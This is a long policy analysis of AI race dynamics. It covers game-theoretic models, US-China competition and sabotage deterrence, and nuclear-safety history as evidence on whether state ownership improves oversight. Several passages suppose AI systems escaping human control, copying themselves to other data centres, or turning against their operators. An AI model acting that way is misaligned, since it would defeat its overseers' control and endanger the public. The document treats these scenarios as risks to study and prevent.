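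But the three companies in Gan's comparison remain separate under the common rule, so the fall from 75% to 4.1% requires a rule that binds all of them, not a merger. If only one company slows down, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. A national project that restrained itself while foreign developers raced would be in a similar position. Voluntary safety audits would not be enough either. Six large AI and chip companies agreed to such audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, but the accord sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model the companies have as much incentive to race as before.

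Gan also finds that if every company immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, companies would slow to the same pace as under a common rule, because none could get ahead by working faster. Real companies publish late and keep some findings secret, and publication would also help foreign rivals. But the result shows that openness, as well as consolidation, could remove the reward for racing.

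### Where the models agree

In all the models, competition can push developers to take more risk than they would if they decided jointly, even when a catastrophe would harm them all. The models differ on how many competitors are most dangerous and whether fear can restrain developers, mainly because they rest on different assumptions, listed in the last column.

| Model | Main result | Assumption behind it |
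|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Fewer teams are usually safer | A team's shortcuts are dangerous only if it wins |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Fragmentation raises the danger | Speed and safety compete for the same resources |
| Polborn | One developer is safest and two are the most dangerous | Any developer can cause a catastrophe, even if it loses |
| Tan | A disaster alone does not slow the race | Waiting does not stop a rival from deploying AGI |
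| Fudenberg and Koh | Two companies may slow down if the danger is high enough | Each can see and respond to the other's speed |
| Gan | A common speed limit greatly lowers the risk | Safety research makes good use of the delay |

The models that compare different numbers of developers most clearly support having only one in the world. A national takeover could not achieve this while another country still had a frontier developer. A change from several companies to one project in each of two countries is more likely, and the models' results differ most for this case. The change looks best if the projects are no more hostile to each other than the companies were and only the winner's AI is dangerous, and worst if the projects are more hostile and either could cause a catastrophe before the race ends.

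## Whether a national project would slow or speed the race with China

If the US government merged its frontier developers after a disaster, pooling their chips and researchers could lengthen the American lead over China, and the project could spend the extra time making its models safer. But Chinese leaders might see the merger as an attempt to dominate them. They could respond by centralizing their own developers, stealing the American models or sabotaging the data centres that train them. A president who had promised to beat China would also struggle to explain to voters why the project should pause.

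One way to combine these effects is to count months:

time for safety = (current lead + gain from pooling − loss from China's response) × share of the lead spent on safety

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States is three months ahead of China, pooling the American developers' resources adds six months, and a faster Chinese effort takes away two. The project then leads by seven months. If it is willing to use half of that lead for safety, it has three and a half months for safety work. If Chinese spies copy its best model, the lead shrinks to almost nothing, whatever the other numbers are.

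A merger would also let the United States use its lead over China to pause, because no American rival could overtake the project in the meantime. A regulator could achieve the same by making separate companies pause together.

### How far ahead the United States is

The American lead is probably short. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on December 3, 2026, the best downloadable Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Earlier in the year, the research group Epoch AI found that downloadable models trailed closed ones by four months on average. Epoch compared types of model rather than countries, but the best downloadable models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. The gap also varies by skill, and in October Epoch put it at six to seven months in cybersecurity.

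These figures cover only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic and OpenAI have stronger unreleased models, so the real lead may be longer, unless Chinese companies are holding back just as much. If the American work moved into a classified project, outsiders could no longer measure the gap, and the Chinese government might assume it was far behind.

A merger would have to multiply the three-month lead by four to twelve to reach the one to three years in Greenblatt's Plan B. It would not give the country any new chips, but it would let one training run use more of the existing ones and stop companies from duplicating one another's work. The government can also try to lengthen the lead without a merger by keeping chips from China. It tightened its chip restrictions again just before the two presidents met in November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails"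 for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

A short lead could matter more if AI systems took over AI research. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year. A three-month lead would then be worth two and a half years of progress at the old pace. But the people in charge would still have only three months to understand what they had built, even if AI systems did much of the safety research for them.

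### The case for racing

Some people want the United States to try to win this race. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out their argument before criticizing it. The argument assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, that domination by an authoritarian state would be terrible, and that China is racing or soon will be. If all four assumptions are true, China would win if only the United States slowed down.

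Supporters of racing often accept that AGI could escape human control. But they argue that researchers learn most about alignment from the most capable models, and that such models could eventually do alignment research themselves. If so, slowing AI down would also slow the work of making it safe. Aschenbrenner wanted to use part of the American lead for safety work, and expected that the lead would also let the United States negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

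This is a serious argument for a merger, because a country that is barely ahead has little time to spare for safety work. But it assumes the government would be willing to give up some of its lead, and the case for racing gives officials a reason to refuse any delay. Whenever a safety team asked for another month, someone could answer that China would use the month to catch up. Officials would be even less willing to wait if the president had already committed a lot of money and political support to winning.

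### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the main assumptions behind the race and argue that they are reasons not to race. They assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a rival with nuclear weapons. They also assume that governments understand this and care most about their own survival.

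If Chinese leaders believed that an American project would soon be able to disable their nuclear weapons, they would have a strong reason to attack it before it was finished. They might choose a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres, hoping that the United States would not risk a nuclear war in reply. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious danger of war, and each undermines the case for racing:

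- China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no rival to beat.
- The project might stay secret, but foreign spies could notice its data centres, electricity use, suppliers and staff.
- China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time to spare for safety.

A national project would gain little if China could keep up by stealing its models. Better security could prevent the theft, but would give China more reason to attack the project. A merger that put everything on one heavily guarded site would also give an attacker a single target.

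The same assumptions make a loss of control more likely. A country could gain a decisive advantage only if its AI improved so fast that others had no time to catch up. Engineers would then have little time to develop new ways of controlling it, and methods that worked on one model might fail on a far more capable successor. Losing control of a system that could defeat any army would also be about the worst possible accident. Even if control held, the few people who had it could use the system against their own country's citizens and institutions.

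Katzke and Futerman give an example of why a government might build superintelligence despite the risk. American officials think there is a 10% chance of losing control if they build it. If they don't, they think there is a 20% chance that China will, which they consider just as bad as losing control. Building it therefore looks safer. But the example leaves out the risk of war. If building it also had a separate 15% chance of provoking a catastrophic war, the total risk would be 23.5%, and holding back would look safer.

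The disagreement can be reduced to how much each country would gain if it alone raced. The table compares the payoffs in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's account of the case for racing with those in Katzke and Futerman's reply. The numbers are illustrative, and higher ones are better for the country concerned.

| What the two countries do | The case for racing | The Manhattan Trap |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 10 each |
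| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

In the middle column, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both race and end up with 2, when they could have had 3 if neither had raced. In the right-hand column, a country should race only if it thinks the other will, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma.

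If q is the chance that the other country holds back, then with the numbers on the right, holding back is worth 10 × q on average, and racing is worth 2 × q + 1 × (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better if q is more than one-ninth, or about 11%. Inspections would not need to be perfect to provide that much confidence. Katzke and Futerman also think that a superintelligence project would be fairly easy to spot, because it would need enormous data centres that look different from most civilian ones.

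However, the threshold depends heavily on the payoff of 2 assumed for racing alone. If a country expected 9 instead, it would need to be more than 50% confident that the other was holding back before it did the same. If it expected more than 10, the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of confidence would be enough. Leaders who thought that alignment was easy and that China would not dare to attack might well expect a high payoff. Inspections could also become harder, because, as Katzke and Futerman acknowledge, better training methods could shrink the data centres needed. The estimates that Barnett cites suggest that this could happen within a few years.

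Their argument is about a project meant to win the race. A government that merged its developers to stop them would be no threat to China, but China would have to know that this was the purpose. Beijing could not learn from satellite images of a data centre what the president had ordered its managers to do.

### Threats of sabotage

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to reach AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Hendrycks and colleagues think China would interfere before such a project succeeded, because the Americans could use a superintelligence to dominate China if they kept control of it, and the AI could endanger everyone, including China, if they lost control.

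China could start by spying on the project. It could then recruit or blackmail an employee to tamper with the training data, or have hackers quietly degrade a model as it trained. If that failed, it could openly attack the cooling systems or nearby power plants, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. The United States could do the same to a Chinese project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction that helped prevent nuclear war. They think it already exists and could delay superintelligence without a treaty.

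Building underground would not offer much protection, in their view. Hackers and disloyal staff could still get in, and a rival could attack during construction, which could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Many of the researchers the project needed would also be Chinese citizens.

On this account, a national project could slow the race only by putting both countries' data centres at risk. To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain in advance how they would respond to a threatening project, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them. A secret project formed in the weeks after a disaster would probably include none of these measures.

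The main objection is that the threat to attack a rival's project may not be credible. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to stop a project. Bombing might be enough, but they find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless computing. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to act. Leaders would be more willing to take the risk if they could see that the other side's AI was improving itself very quickly. By then, though, the AI might have copied itself elsewhere, and destroying one data centre would not remove the copies.

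If the objection is right, an American project would carry less risk of war than Katzke and Futerman fear, but the race would also lack a restraint that Hendrycks and colleagues rely on. Half-believed threats could be the most dangerous, because one government might continue, believing the other was bluffing.

### Whether China is racing

The newest of these papers appeared in October 2026. The "triple risk" in its title is that a country that races could lose the race, start a war or lose control of its AI. Rendall and colleagues focus on loss of control, which earlier arms races did not involve. Two of the three researchers also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the two papers are not independent support for the same view.

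China may not be racing towards superintelligence at all. Its government, at least in public, does not talk or act as though it were trying to get there first. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that people linked to the United States, many of them in the technology industry, created almost the whole story of such a race. American policy hasn't consistently fitted that story either, since Washington has at times let Nvidia sell China powerful chips. If China is not racing, a conspicuous American project could prompt it to start.

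Supporters of racing can reply that public statements are poor evidence of what a secretive government plans. They can also point out that Chinese companies got within about three months of the American frontier without an obvious national push, so China would start close behind if its government later decided to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might make sense if the other side were certain to race, but they don't think such certainty is realistic, and they add that each country can influence what the other does.

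Rendall and colleagues also answer Aschenbrenner, whose plan requires the United States to reach superintelligence without provoking a war and then persuade or force China to accept American safety rules. The plan also needs an American government that wants strict rules. They see little sign of this in the Trump administration, which has announced that it wants global dominance in AI. This is a good objection to giving the current administration a longer lead, but a weaker one to giving that lead to a government that took over AI developers after a disaster to prevent another.

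A more modest proposal, which would work even without a treaty, is for rival countries to share what they learn about alignment. Each has a reason to do so, because no country benefits when its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. A national project could share safety methods in the same way, although officials used to keeping secrets might worry that the methods would also help China build better models.

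### What scenarios and war games show

In *AI 2027*, China merges the work of its leading companies in mid-2026 and steals the leading American company's model early the next year. The United States merges its own companies' work later, after a safety pause has allowed China to catch up, so the American merger does not cause the Chinese centralization or the theft. American hackers try to retaliate for the theft, but the Chinese data centres are too well protected for them to do much damage. This outcome is closer to the critics' view of sabotage than to that of Hendrycks and colleagues.

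The scenario is one team's forecast written as a story, and its writers decided how China would behave. War games at least leave such decisions to the players. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and companies that compete to develop advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) draws lessons from 43 games that facilitators ran over four years. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises sometimes changed the direction of a game completely.

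The players who were behind regularly turned to military conflict. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, whom Katzke and Futerman quote, explain that without an earlier treaty, a losing country could see its rival's AI as a threat to its own existence and feel justified in attacking. This supports the warning about war and suggests that an agreement is most useful if governments reach it before one of them is clearly about to win.

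But 43 games cannot show how likely a war would be. The lessons come from facilitators' observations rather than from an experiment comparing games with and without a national project. The designers' rules determine how powerful AI becomes and how quickly. People playing a president for a few hours may also attack more readily than a real president, whose cities would be at risk.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

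The two governments talked about AI throughout 2026 while continuing to compete. After Trump visited Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry said the two governments had agreed to hold official talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They reached more specific agreements when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September and when the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November.

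| Date | Agreement | Form |
|---|---|---|
| September | Regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI | Published texts from both governments |
| September | A channel for communicating about AI incidents | Published texts from both governments |
| November | "Minimum guardrails" for AI | Reported after the meeting, without details |
| November | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Spoken statement by the US treasury secretary |

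The two governments' September texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where the Chinese government writes "AI", a term Trump dislikes. The governments also promised to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. CBS reported that the summit produced no major breakthrough, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from growing.

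Before the November meeting, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the talks would cover methods for testing models and a direct way for the two countries to warn each other of serious incidents. He also said they would keep competing, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two days before the meeting, officials had not said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

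The military agreement is the least certain. Bessent described it to CNBC on November 20, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America did not find it in any of the written statements released after the talks, and neither government has explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). None of the year's agreements limits how fast either country may develop AI, so none would stop a race between two national projects.

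### After an accident or an attack

A disaster could slow or speed the race depending on whom people blamed. In Katzke and Futerman's example, officials compare a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence with a 20% chance that China will build one first. If an American model escaped and caused a blackout, and officials raised their estimate of the chance of losing control to 25%, holding back would look safer than building. If they instead blamed Chinese hackers for the blackout and raised their estimate of the chance that China would build first to 40%, building would look safer, even if they also put the chance of losing control at 25%.

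An accident might therefore make talks possible, especially if China had suffered one too or feared that it would be next. The September agreements followed weeks of calls from prominent people in technology and politics for stricter rules, though that doesn't prove that public alarm caused the agreements. Xi called for safeguards at that summit while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). An American disaster might bring their positions closer. But a president would find it much harder to negotiate with a government that voters blamed for deaths at home.

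Investigators might also take months to find out who was responsible. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are so unpredictable that sabotage can look like an ordinary failure. After an attack, officials might make the opposite mistake and blame Chinese sabotage for an ordinary failure in the new national project. Even an accident could alarm Beijing, because China might have seen the American companies as commercial rivals but would now see the US government taking charge of models that had already escaped once.

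The incident channel could help if it was working by then. Washington could tell Beijing within hours that it did not suspect China, and could explain before announcing a takeover that it meant to halt training. Beijing would have little reason to accept this on trust and would want evidence. Katzke and Futerman think that no promise is strong enough when a country's survival is at stake. A drop in the data centres' electricity use would be some evidence that training had stopped, but the same machines run models for ordinary customers, so their power use might hardly fall. Inspectors could check more reliably, but the American government would have to admit Chinese officials to its most sensitive sites only weeks after a national emergency.

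## Whether governments police their own programmes strictly

If Chinese inspectors had no access, the American government would have to supervise its national AI project alone. Supporters of a takeover often assume that the government would be stricter with its own project than companies are with theirs, because officials have no shareholders to please. Nuclear history is a good test of this assumption, since governments owned the most dangerous plants for decades and often ran them in secret while racing a rival.

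Governments have mostly policed their own programmes badly. Within thirty days in the autumn of 1957, serious accidents happened at American, Soviet and British plants that made nuclear bombs or the material for them, and all three governments hid much of what had gone wrong. The US Navy, however, has put reactors in more than 200 ships with a very good safety record, although its programme is military and largely secret.

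### The Windscale fire

Britain built two reactors at Windscale, on the north-west coast of England, to make plutonium for its first atomic bombs. Each was a block of graphite with channels that held uranium fuel in aluminium cans. Fans cooled the cans by blowing air past them and up a tall chimney. From 1954 a state body, the UK Atomic Energy Authority, ran the reactors, designed the bombs that used their plutonium, and decided for itself whether the reactors were safe.

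In the mid-1950s the British government wanted a hydrogen bomb quickly because an international ban on testing seemed possible. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan also hoped that a British hydrogen bomb would persuade the United States to resume the sharing of nuclear secrets that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had largely stopped. The bomb designers needed more plutonium and tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that the reactors were not designed to make. To produce tritium, engineers loaded rods of lithium and magnesium into the core. They also switched to slightly enriched uranium and cut back the aluminium in the fuel cans, including the fins that helped to cool them. Output rose, but the core ran hotter, and the thermometers were no longer at its hottest spots.

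Neutrons caused a separate problem in the graphite by knocking carbon atoms out of place, which stored energy that could later escape as a burst of heat. Operators released the energy safely by shutting the reactor down and warming the graphite until the atoms settled back. Each release interrupted production, and by 1957 the Authority was leaving longer gaps between releases.

On 7 October 1957, operators began a release in one of the reactors. The next morning the graphite seemed from their instruments to be cooling too soon, so they heated it again. Fuel caught fire in a part of the core that the thermometers covered badly. When the operators noticed the temperature rising on 10 October, they turned up the fans, which fed the flames. Workers who opened an inspection hole saw fuel glowing red. They pushed out what they could with steel poles and then tried carbon dioxide, which had no effect.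 On 11 October the deputy general manager, Tom Tuohy, had water pumped in despite the risk of an explosion and then cut off the air, and the fire went out.

The chimneys had filters only because the physicist John Cockcroft insisted on them when construction was well advanced. Colleagues called them "Cockcroft's Folly". The filters caught much of the radioactive dust, but iodine escaped, and the authorities threw away milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland. Later estimates put eventual cancer deaths at around 100, though studies of the population point to fewer.

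Sir William Penney, who led the Authority's bomb design, chaired the inquiry. Despite this conflict of interest, his report was frank about poor instruments and muddled responsibilities as well as the operators' decisions. Macmillan was negotiating with President Eisenhower over nuclear cooperation and feared that the report would make Congress doubt British competence. He kept it secret and published a shorter account that put more of the blame on the operators. Congress relaxed its rules on nuclear sharing in 1958. The public did not see Penney's full report until 1988.

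In 1959, Parliament responded to the fire with a law that required nuclear operators to obtain a licence and accept inspections. The law exempted sites run by the Authority, the state body whose plant had caught fire.

Haste was only one cause of the fire, since nobody fully understood how graphite behaved. A private contractor with the same orders might have made the same mistakes, but an outside regulator with no production target could have stopped the reactor until somebody explained how it would handle a job it was not designed for.

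### The Kyshtym explosion

Eleven days before workers discovered the Windscale fire, a tank of liquid radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a secret Soviet plutonium plant in the Urals. The tank's cooling system had failed and the staff had not repaired it, so the waste dried out and overheated. Fallout spread over an area where roughly 270,000 people lived. The authorities moved 10,000 to 12,000 of them, some only after many months, and did not tell them why. People now call it the Kyshtym disaster, after a nearby town, because the plant's own city did not appear on public maps.

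Few people abroad knew about the explosion until 1976, when the exiled Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev mentioned it in a magazine article. The head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed the story as rubbish. Medvedev then worked out much of what had happened from Soviet research papers on wildlife around radioactive lakes, although the papers did not say where the lakes were. In 1977 the CIA released documents showing that it had known about the explosion for years. The Soviet government admitted it in 1989.

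This secrecy made other plants less safe too. Engineers in the United States were storing similar waste in tanks, and for about twenty years most of them could not learn from the worst accident of its kind.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

The American government also made one agency responsible for both bombs and safety. In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission to continue making weapons, help private companies build nuclear power stations, and protect the public from those stations. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999*, published by the commission's successor, Walker (2000) describes how these duties clashed.

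In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to the Atomic Energy Commission to build an advanced type of reactor within thirty miles of Detroit and Toledo. The commission's panel of outside experts had too little information to be confident that the reactor would be safe there. While the application was under review, the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the ground-breaking. The governor of Michigan asked for the experts' report, and the commission refused. In August it approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the company settle the safety questions before starting the reactor. Harold Vance, who voted in favour, said that waiting for the answers "might delay a very important program". In 1966 a loose metal plate blocked the coolant and part of the reactor's fuel melted, but the building contained the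 radioactivity.

Congress learned of the experts' doubts from Thomas Murray, the commissioner who voted against the permit. It then passed a law requiring the panel's reports to be public and the commission to hold a hearing on every reactor application. The commission disliked these reforms but accepted them because the same bill gave reactor owners accident insurance, which the commission wanted. Congress was not a neutral overseer either, since its atomic energy committee kept pressing the commission to get reactors built faster and threatened to make it build some itself.

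Between 1965 and 1970, the commission's licensing and inspection work grew by about 600%, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50%. It also moved money from safety research on existing reactor types to developing a new one, the fast breeder. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers tested emergency cooling on a model core nine inches long. About 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the break in the pipe without reaching the core.

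The tests cast doubt on the calculations behind real cooling systems, though they did not prove that those systems would fail, because the model was very different from a real reactor. The commission tried to keep the results from the public and Congress while it wrote new rules. Utilities were complaining about slow licensing, and the commission wanted President Nixon's support for the fast breeder. The news came out anyway, and the public hearings that followed took 135 days.

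According to Walker, the commission often imposed cautious safety requirements that the industry opposed, and it never promised that accidents were impossible. But its officials found it easier to assume that somebody would solve a safety problem than that somebody would build a reactor. The commission's ambitions could therefore influence its judgment without anyone acting in bad faith.

In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, giving its research work to one new agency and its regulation of civilian nuclear power to another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Critics had wanted such a split for years, but it happened partly because President Nixon wanted faster reactor licensing during the energy crisis of 1973–74 and asked for a new agency.

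### America's weapons plants

When Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, the weapons plants went to the Energy Research and Development Administration, and later to the Department of Energy, instead of to the new independent regulator. The department made the bombs and also judged whether the plants were safe.

The US government's early record of policing its own nuclear weapons plants was poor. In December 1949, it released radioactive iodine from its Hanford plant in Washington state to test ways of detecting Soviet plutonium production. The amount was several hundred times what later escaped from Three Mile Island, and people living downwind did not learn about it until 1986. At Rocky Flats, a bomb factory near Denver, a fire in September 1957 burned through the filters and let plutonium escape. Local people learned how far the contamination had spread only after another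 fire in 1969, when independent scientists tested the soil.

In 1988 Congress set up an independent safety board for the nuclear weapons plants, but the board could only make recommendations. The following year, FBI agents raided the Rocky Flats plant to look for evidence of environmental crimes. The private contractor that ran the plant later pleaded guilty and paid $18.5 million. Punishing the government itself was harder. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that Ohio could not fine the Department of Energy for past pollution at a uranium plant, because Congress had not clearly given up the federal government's immunity from such fines. Congress gave up part of that immunity later that year.

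### How the Navy kept its reactors safe

The Navy's reactor programme, now called Naval Reactors, began in 1948 under Hyman Rickover, a naval engineer. NASA (2003) studied the programme to improve the safety of its own space flights, and reported that by 2003 it had developed 27 reactor designs, installed them in 210 ships and run them for more than 5,400 reactor-years. The Navy says it has never had a reactor accident.

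NASA traced this record partly to central technical authority. One office is responsible for every naval reactor from design to maintenance, so nobody can blame a fault on another department. An important decision needs the agreement of every technical manager whose work it affects, as well as the manager in charge of the schedule. Rickover also held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, so a naval commander who wanted a shortcut had to get past an official who did not answer only to the Navy. The programme still belongs jointly to the Navy and the Department of Energy.

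Rickover ran the programme for 34 years, and his successors serve eight-year terms. Many military officers change jobs every few years and can leave a problem to the next person. A director who stays much longer will probably still be in charge when a weak design starts to fail.

The programme also tries to bring disagreements into the open. It expects managers to arrange a critical examination of a proposal even if nobody objects to it. Staff study other organizations' disasters, including the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Crews train for more than a year before they qualify to operate a reactor, and engineers can test new designs in a reactor on land before installing them in ships.

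NASA thinks Naval Reactors does not need a separate safety office because safety is part of everybody's job there. But the study recommended stronger independent safety organizations for NASA itself. An agency that went without a safety office, as Naval Reactors does, but lacked its long training, stable staff and habit of dissent could end up with very little oversight.

Outsiders can check only some of this record. A Naval Reactors official helped verify NASA's description of the programme, and the programme wrote its own latest workplace safety report, *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report* (Mueller, Gang and Petit, 2026). The report gives a rate of 0.73 injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked in 2025, compared with 2.6 across American general industry in 2024. It also records no work-related deaths at the programme's Department of Energy sites in 40 years.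 These figures cover ordinary workplace accidents, not reactor safety, and many of the staff are engineers and scientists whose work is less dangerous than factory work. Even so, a serious reactor accident would have been hard to hide for decades from thousands of sailors and the foreign ports they visited.

The Soviet navy's reactor programme was also military, secret and state-owned, but it had several serious accidents, which shows how much depended on the way the Americans ran theirs. In 1961 the submarine K-19 lost its reactor coolant, and eight of the crew died of radiation exposure within weeks. In 1985 another submarine's reactor exploded during refuelling and killed ten people.

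The US Navy also responded well to a disaster of its own. In April 1963 the nuclear submarine Thresher sank with 129 people on board, probably after a pipe failed. Within a year the Navy had started SUBSAFE, a programme that certifies the systems keeping water out of a submarine. The Navy has not lost a certified submarine since. A military organization can therefore become stricter with itself after a disaster, although the Thresher disaster killed the Navy's own people and had a cause that engineers could understand and fix.

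### Whether public owners break more rules

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) compared thousands of public and private facilities subject to the same American environmental laws, which gives better evidence of how public owners usually behave than a few famous cases can.

They expected public agencies to break the rules more often than private companies. A company can usually pass the cost of compliance on to its customers, whereas an agency has to persuade politicians to pay. Fines are also less effective against an agency, because the money comes from the public that the regulator is supposed to protect. A regulator can threaten to close a company, but it could not credibly threaten to close the Navy. Agencies may also have political allies who can get them an exemption.

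Suppose that meeting a pollution rule costs $10 million and the fine for breaking it is $25 million (these numbers are invented). A company with a 50% chance of being fined expects to lose $12.5 million by breaking the rule, so it complies. A public agency with only a 40% chance of being fined expects to lose $10 million by breaking the rule. Complying would cost it $14 million, because obtaining the money takes political effort worth another $4 million, so it breaks the rule.

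For air pollution, Konisky and Teodoro studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals between 2000 and 2011. Governments owned 11% of the plants and 18% of the hospitals. For drinking water, they studied 4,277 utilities between 2010 and 2013, each serving at least 10,000 people. Governments owned 89% of these. The comparisons adjusted for factors such as facility size, local poverty and each facility's state.

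| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking clean-air rules | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious clean-air violations | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Violating drinking-water health standards | 14% more violations | Yes |
| Failing to test or report on water properly | 29% more violations | Yes |
| Paying a financial penalty for clean-air violations | About 20% less likely | Yes |
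| Receiving any sanction for clean-air violations | About 1% less likely | No |
| Facing formal action over water violations | About 3% less likely | No |

The evidence that public facilities break more rules is stronger than the evidence that regulators are lenient with them. The differences are small in absolute terms. In a typical year, a public power plant or hospital was about one percentage point more likely than a private one to break clean-air rules. When Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of large polluter, the difference was no longer statistically significant, perhaps because the facilities varied so much.

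Ownership may not have caused all of the difference. Governments sometimes run the services that no company wants, and these may be harder to run well. Konisky himself warned against simplistic conclusions, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015). A 2008 study of water utilities by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded that ownership made little difference. Konisky and Teodoro reply that the study's detailed results did show several differences, which broadly agree with their own findings after allowing for the different methods.

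Most of the public facilities belonged to cities, counties and other local bodies. A national AI project would have far more money than a town's water department, so it could more easily afford to comply. It would also have more powerful allies, which would make it much harder for a regulator to punish.

### Whether the profit motive makes plants less safe

The case for a takeover also assumes that owners who want profits will neglect safety. Researchers got a chance to test this around 2000, when about half of America's commercial nuclear reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to companies that sold power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would cut corners.

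In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold and those that were not, which removes trends that affected every reactor. She found that safety improved after the sales, as measured by unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation. In an article for general readers, Hausman (2014) suggested that the new owners maintained their plants better because they lost a lot of money whenever a plant stood idle. She also cited research showing that the sold reactors had increased their output by ten percentage points.

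Later work supports the increase in output more clearly than the improvement in safety. *Electricity Market Deregulation* (2019), a replication with more years of data, also found that output rose. But when Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods, the effect on unplanned shutdowns became much smaller, and it was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. The safest conclusion is that selling the reactors did not make them noticeably less safe.

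These studies do not compare state ownership with private ownership, because the utilities that sold the reactors also belonged to private investors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also continued to regulate all the reactors. Hausman thinks her result might not hold without a strong regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant. Minor incidents are an imperfect guide to the chance of a catastrophe, which is too rare to measure directly.

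Strict licensing may have made reactors safer. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that American reactors reported fewer safety events if their operating licences had taken longer to review, and that reviews took longer when state governments were more involved. The link between longer reviews and fewer events is only a correlation, since careful companies might have invited more thorough reviews. But if reviewers had simply spent longer on the worst reactors, those reactors would probably have had more safety events afterwards.

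### What carries over to an AI project

This evidence suggests that ownership matters less than whether the overseer is independent of the mission. At Windscale and the Atomic Energy Commission, the people who judged safety were also responsible for delivering bombs or power stations. The owners of the private reactors in Hausman's study wanted profits, but a separate agency could shut the reactors down. Naval Reactors is a partial exception because it sets and enforces its own safety rules, but its head does not command the submarines and can refuse an operational shortcut.

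Ownership still matters somewhat, because a government can classify its mistakes and is hard to fine. A government AI project would therefore need a more independent overseer than a private developer does to be policed as strictly. If a takeover abolished an outside regulator and left safety to the project's managers, oversight would probably weaken.

Safety also served the Navy's mission, an advantage that an AI project might lack. A submarine whose reactor fails cannot fight, and one bad accident could have closed foreign ports to the whole nuclear fleet. An AI model with dangerous goals might work very well until it turned against its operators, and testing it would slow the project down in a race. In 2003 a representative of Naval Reactors warned a safety board that the programme's lessons might not suit organizations with a different mission or culture.

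AI also changes much faster than reactors. Naval Reactors developed 27 designs in 55 years, or about one every two years, and had time to learn from each. A frontier model can fall behind within about three months, so its replacement may be in training before anyone understands its faults. A long-serving director could still help an AI project, but would have to judge many more designs with much less evidence about each.

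A clean record would also be weaker evidence of safety for an AI project than for a reactor programme. If an event has never happened in n independent trials, statisticians can be 95% confident that its probability per trial is below roughly 3/n. With no accidents in 5,400 reactor-years, that limit would be about 1 in 1,800 per reactor-year. For an AI project that had trained ten frontier models without a catastrophe, it would be about 26% per model. This calculation also assumes that the models are equally dangerous, but each new one is usually more capable than the last.

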